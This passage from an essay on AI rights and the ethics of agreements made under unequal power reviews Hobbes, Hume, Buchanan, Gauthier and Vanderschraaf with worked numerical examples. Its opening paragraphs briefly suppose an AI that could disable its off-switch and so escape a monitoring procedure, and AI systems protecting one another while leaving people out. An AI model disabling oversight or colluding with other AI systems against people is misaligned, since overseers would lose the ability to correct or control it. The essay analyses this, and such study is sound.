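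*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes combining legal rights for AI with an open procedure for monitoring and responding to dangerous systems. The paper argues that AI might accept a fair and predictable system, but acknowledges that success depends on people paying for it and on AI accepting limits on its freedom. A widening power gap makes the second condition harder to meet, because an AI that can disable the off-switch no longer has to accept the procedure, however fair it is.

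*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes relying on other AI systems for enforcement. Each system would own its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computing power it needs to exist. There would be many systems, built differently and in different countries, and each would want legal protection from the others as well as from people. This resembles the competition among rulers that protected medieval merchants.

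But the systems could protect one another without including people in the arrangement. There may also be fewer independent systems than *Against Coercion* predicts. Salib and Goldstein think that millions of copies with the same goals might act as a single party, and that the first system of this kind might draw investment away from rivals.

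## Can an agreement made under threat last, and is it fair?

A deal made under threat lasts only if both parties keep to it. The weak party agreed because it expected something worse if it refused, and it may stop complying once the threat is gone.

Thomas Hobbes held in *Leviathan* (1651) that a promise made under threat is binding. Where there is no government, a captive who promises a ransom in return for his life owes it, because he received his life in exchange. But a captive in chains has promised nothing, so Hobbes thought he could justly escape or even kill his captor. His duty to obey begins when the captor releases him in return for a promise of service.

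### Rough equality and Hume's exception

Hobbes assumes that people are roughly equal in their power to harm one another. He writes that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Everyone therefore has something to fear from everyone else, and a reason to accept a peace in which all give up the freedom to attack. The assumption of rough equality is reasonable for individuals, since even a very strong man has to sleep, but less so for a state with guards on duty all night, or where the weak cannot reach the strong or organise against them.

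In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak in body and mind to make people feel the effects of their resentment. He wrote that people would owe these creatures "gentle usage" but would not "lie under any restraint of justice" toward them, and that the creatures could own nothing.

Hume thought that people respect property and keep promises because each of them gains when the others do the same. Creatures too weak to steal from people would offer nothing by promising not to. *Hume on Resentment* points out that such creatures can obey orders, give up possessions and resent their position, but on Hume's view they fall outside justice because their resentment has no effect.

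Hume then mentioned the Europeans in the Americas, who had been "tempted to imagine" that they stood in this position towards the native peoples, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, notes that Hume doesn't explain why their conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. Perhaps Hume thought the Europeans had exaggerated their superiority. A century later, Lakota fighters made their resentment felt by forcing the United States to abandon its forts.

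The "gentle usage" that Hume thought people would owe to rational creatures too weak to resist them might amount to a great deal. He thought that the rich had a moral obligation to give some of what they could spare to people in need, and British law at the time required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants. Sugden argues that for Hume such duties can be as strict as the duty to repay a debt, and differ from it only in the feelings that produce them. But the creatures could do nothing if their masters lost those feelings.

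### Starting from what force has produced

The American economist James Buchanan accepted that agreements would reflect the power of those who made them. *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) begins with a world without law, in which people produce goods, steal them and defend them. Eventually nobody gains by changing how much effort they put into each activity, and Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution. Everyone could then save effort by disarming, and the property rights they agree on start from what each person was already getting.

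In the earlier contest between a party with 99 units of resources and one with 1, fighting left them with 81 and 9. Without fighting, they could have produced 100 together. If they disarmed and split the extra 10 equally, they would get 86 and 14.

Buchanan asked what people would agree to, and he did not claim that the natural distribution was fair. He wrote that if the gap in power is large enough, the agreement may resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence. He also expected people to keep comparing their share with what they would get if the agreement broke down. A party whose power had grown could demand new terms, much as the rising side does in Powell's model.

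### Gauthier's masters and slaves

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier doubted that an agreement made under threat would survive once the threat was gone. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tells a story about a society in which masters hold slaves by force. Coercion is expensive for the masters and miserable for the slaves, so both would gain if the masters gave it up and the slaves went on serving willingly on better terms. They agree to do this, and the masters dismantle their means of coercion. The former slaves then stop serving, because they had agreed only in order to escape coercion, which has now ended.

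The first section's figures help to show why forced work stops. Forced workers produce 70. They keep 30 and the guards cost 25, which leaves 15 for the masters. Suppose that as free workers they would produce 100 with the masters' tools and 80 without them. The next table assumes that the two sides share any gains from an agreement equally.

| Arrangement | Masters get | Workers get |
|---|---|---|
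| Forced work | 15 | 30 |
| Free work, with forced work as the starting point | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| The two sides go their separate ways | 0 | 80 |
| Free work, with separation as the starting point | 10 | 90 |

While the guards are there, 57.5 looks much better to the workers than 30, but once the guards have gone, the workers can get 80 by leaving.

Gauthier concludes that the starting point must leave out whatever either side has gained by making the other worse off than it would have been in that side's absence. He adapts this rule, which he calls the Lockean proviso, from John Locke's condition that people who take land must leave enough for others. The proviso rules out forced work as a starting point, so the workers start at 80 and end up with 90.

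One of Gauthier's reasons is about fairness. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes him as saying that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". An even split of the gains does not show that an agreement is fair if one side was in chains when the talks began.

His other reason is about self-interest. People who will keep any agreement that improves on their present position give others a reason to worsen that position first. Suppose conquering the workers costs the masters 200, equivalent to 10 a year at a discount factor of 0.95. If the workers would later serve willingly for 57.5, conquest is worth 42.5 − 10 = 32.5 a year to the masters. If the workers would only work under guard, conquest is worth 15 − 10 = 5 a year, and the masters would do better to leave them free and earn 10 a year from a fair agreement.

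Gauthier therefore thinks it rational to be disposed to keep fair agreements but not exploitative ones, which he calls narrow compliance. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, amends the definition of narrow compliance to deal with a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman had found. The argument also depends on the masters knowing in advance how the workers will behave, and Gauthier assumes that people can usually, though not always, recognize each other's dispositions.

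The proviso can also work against the weaker side. In the contest with resources of 99 and 1, the weak party gets its 9 by fighting over what the strong party produces. Gauthier's rule disregards this gain as well, so the two start from the 99 and 1 they could produce if neither attacked the other. Disarming adds nothing to these amounts, so the weak party ends up with 1, compared with 14 under Buchanan's approach.

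### A party that can coerce again

Gauthier's argument works less well after a conquest than before it. Once the masters have spent the 200, forced work brings them 15 a year and the fair agreement only 10, so they will keep the workers under guard. Refusing any unfair agreement might have deterred the conquest, but workers who still refuse afterwards remain slaves on 30 when they could have had 57.5.

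The masters in the story could not easily bring coercion back. If they could recall the guards at any moment at no cost, workers thinking of leaving would have to compare 57.5 with 30, and they would probably keep working. The agreement could last as long as the threat did, with most of the guards idle. It would look peaceful, but the workers would comply for the same reason as before. Hobbes would say they had a duty to keep their promise, while Gauthier would say they had no reason to keep it except fear.

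Gauthier holds that it is rational to accept the proviso only if one expects to gain from cooperation. So on his own theory, a strong party that earns more by force than from a fair agreement has no reason to accept the proviso. If the guards cost 35, forced work would bring the masters only 5, and they would prefer the fair agreement. In that case the cost of coercion restrains them, as it did the employers deciding whether to hire guards. If force paid better, the proviso could restrain them only if they already cared about fairness.

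The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, who also regards justice as a system of rules that benefits everyone, makes a related criticism in *Strategic Justice* (2019). *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) quotes his complaint that Gauthier's starting point already contains too much of the morality that the agreement was supposed to produce. He argues that secure property is one of the main things people gain by cooperating, so Gauthier cannot assume that they have it before they agree. Vanderschraaf thinks Gauthier has in effect added Locke's natural rights to the theory.

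Like Nash's threat game, Buchanan's approach lets the stronger side's power to do harm shape the agreement. John Rawls objected to this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice" (quoted in Van Schoelandt 2022, *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*). Buchanan can explain why a very strong party would keep an agreement, but the terms may be close to slavery. Gauthier's terms are fairer in the masters' case, but a very strong party may have no reason to offer them.

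### People with nothing to offer

Gauthier's masters at least wanted something from their slaves, but his theory has a harder problem with people whose cooperation is worth nothing to anyone else. Like Vanderschraaf's, it is a theory of justice as mutual advantage, which holds that the rules of justice are the ones self-interested people would accept because they all gain from them. Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta*, gives the example of people who grow tomatoes together. If a stranger who did not help asks for some, sharing them would be generous, but justice does not require it.

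The example seems much less innocent if the stranger is starving and too disabled to grow anything. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry objected that people usually think justice matters most when power is very unequal, but under this theory it stops applying when the gap becomes too wide. In 1990, the philosopher Allen Buchanan (not the economist James Buchanan) distinguished justice based on what people contribute from justice based on features of the people themselves, such as their needs. Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories based on a contract for mutual benefit fail disabled people, poor people in other countries and animals.

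Gauthier accepted much of this. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He thought moral intuitions carried little weight against a theory of rational choice. The proviso does not help these groups much, since it forbids making people worse off but does not require helping them. Gauthier accepted that a rich man may feast while a poor woman starves at his gate, as long as she would be no better off if he did not exist.

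One reply is that nearly everyone contributes something. Stephen Hawking, for example, was severely disabled and did outstanding work in physics. How much an impairment limits someone's contribution also depends on how society is arranged. A person who cannot walk is much less disabled in a city with ramps. But as Eriksson points out, self-interested people would build the ramps only if the extra work they got in return was worth more than the cost, so some disabled people would still be left out.

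Some also suggest that people can contribute just by obeying the law. But like Hume's creatures, someone who could do little damage by breaking the law has almost nothing to offer by obeying it. Others suggest that disabled people are protected because productive people love them. Eriksson replies that a severely disabled child may outlive its parents, and that nobody's food should depend on whether someone who is free to mistreat them finds them lovable.

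Sugden's defence of Hume applies here too. If people have strong duties of humanity, the disabled may get what they need even though justice does not require it. This answers the charge that the theory would leave them to starve, as long as the strong feel these duties and act on them. Barry's objection still stands, because he thinks the weak have a claim of justice against the strong.

### Rules that protect people who cannot contribute

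Vanderschraaf (2011) argues in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* that the objection assumes only contributors may share in the benefits. He thinks that mutual advantage does not require this, and that people can sustain a rule under which everyone who can contribute does so. In a later book, he supports the claim with a repeated game, which Eriksson describes in detail.

In each round of the game, people are paired and assigned roles at random. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other person. An active recipient can reject the offer and destroy the good, which makes the pairing an ultimatum game. If the recipient is inactive, they can do nothing, and the pairing is a dictator game. The same person may be a provider in one round and inactive in another, just as a healthy worker may later fall ill.

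The rule is to offer half to anyone who is innocent and nothing to anyone who is guilty. People become guilty by offering an innocent person less than half. Inactive people never have to do anything to remain innocent. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one, however generous. A provider who keeps everything when paired with an inactive person therefore gains half a good that day, but later gets nothing as a recipient and loses what he produces whenever he meets an active recipient. As in other repeated games, he shares if he values the future enough.

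Most people can gain from universal sharing because it works as insurance. Vanderschraaf considers someone who is paired with an inactive person whenever he provides. If he is himself inactive more than 29.29 percent of the time, he still does better under universal sharing than under a rule of sharing only with active people. This threshold follows if, for example, he is inactive whenever he is not providing, and half the good is worth about 71 percent as much to him as all of it. If all of the good is worth 100 to him, universal sharing always gives him about 71. The other rule gives him 100 when he provides and nothing when he is inactive, which averages less than 71 once he is inactive more than about 29 percent of the time.

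Eriksson's main objection is that healthy people could do even better by insuring one another and leaving out those who will never be able to contribute. A simpler game from Sugden, based on collections that British workers once held for sick workmates, shows how much they would save. Suppose one of 100 workers falls sick each week. Ten of the 100 can never contribute, but each of the others, when well, can give a contribution that costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick person. The next table gives the average gain over 100 weeks to each of the 90 who can contribute.

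| Rule | Cost of contributions | Value of help received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collections for everyone | 99 | 267 | 168 |
| Collections only for those who can contribute | 89 | 267 | 178 |

Helping everyone is much better for the 90 than having no collections, and this would remain true for contributors as long as at least 35 of the 100 could contribute. But each of the 90 would gain another 10 if they excluded the other ten people.

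Once the inclusive rule exists, though, nobody gains by breaking it alone. In Sugden's game, a worker who refuses to contribute loses his good standing and gets no help until he next makes a required contribution. Refusing saves him 1 today, but he has a 1 percent chance of being sick next week and going without help worth 267, an expected loss of 2.67. He therefore contributes unless he cares very little about next week, even when the person he is asked to help can never repay him.

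Both rules are stable, so self-interest does not determine which one a society will have. In Eriksson's view, Vanderschraaf has shown that self-interested people could protect the vulnerable, but has given them no reason to choose a rule that does. She thinks that replacing "contribute" with "contribute if you can" brings in a moral assumption from outside, which is what Vanderschraaf accuses Gauthier of doing. Sugden also denies that the relationship between the 90 and the ten is mutually advantageous. He suggests that workers used to helping one another might extend the rule out of humanity, or because it is a small step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who can".

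Van Schoelandt separates three forms of the objection that a system of mutual advantage doesn't protect people who never contribute. Vanderschraaf's game answers the claim that such a system can't protect them. But no theory of mutual advantage can guarantee their protection, and Van Schoelandt thinks defenders of these theories have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. How likely protection is depends on the society and is still an open question.

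Some evidence suggests that people do set up insurance of this kind. The Human Generosity Project's *What are “Need-Based Transfers”?* describes osotua, partnerships among the Maasai of East Africa in which people give according to need, without keeping accounts. In the project's computer simulations, groups that gave this way survived better than groups that tracked debts. But the Maasai also have debts, and the project's explanation is that giving according to need suits misfortunes nobody can predict, while people can arrange exchanges of favours for needs they see coming. A permanent disability creates predictable needs, and the person who has it may have no favours to exchange. Eriksson thinks people may have evolved to share even in such cases because keeping track of who could never repay was not worth the trouble.

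Protection also depends on people finding out who has broken the rule. In computer simulations of a different game about keeping agreements, Vanderschraaf found that reputation did not effectively deter cheating when news travelled only by private communication. He concluded that a community has to be organised well enough for everyone to know who has cheated, and to know that the others know. The medieval merchants' guilds had the same difficulty when they organised a boycott.

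An extremely strong party does not fit the assumptions of either game. If it is never sick or inactive, it gains nothing from the insurance. If nobody can destroy what it produces and it needs nothing from anyone, it loses nothing by being guilty. Others may still be able to protect a powerless party, but only if they can withhold something the strong party wants.
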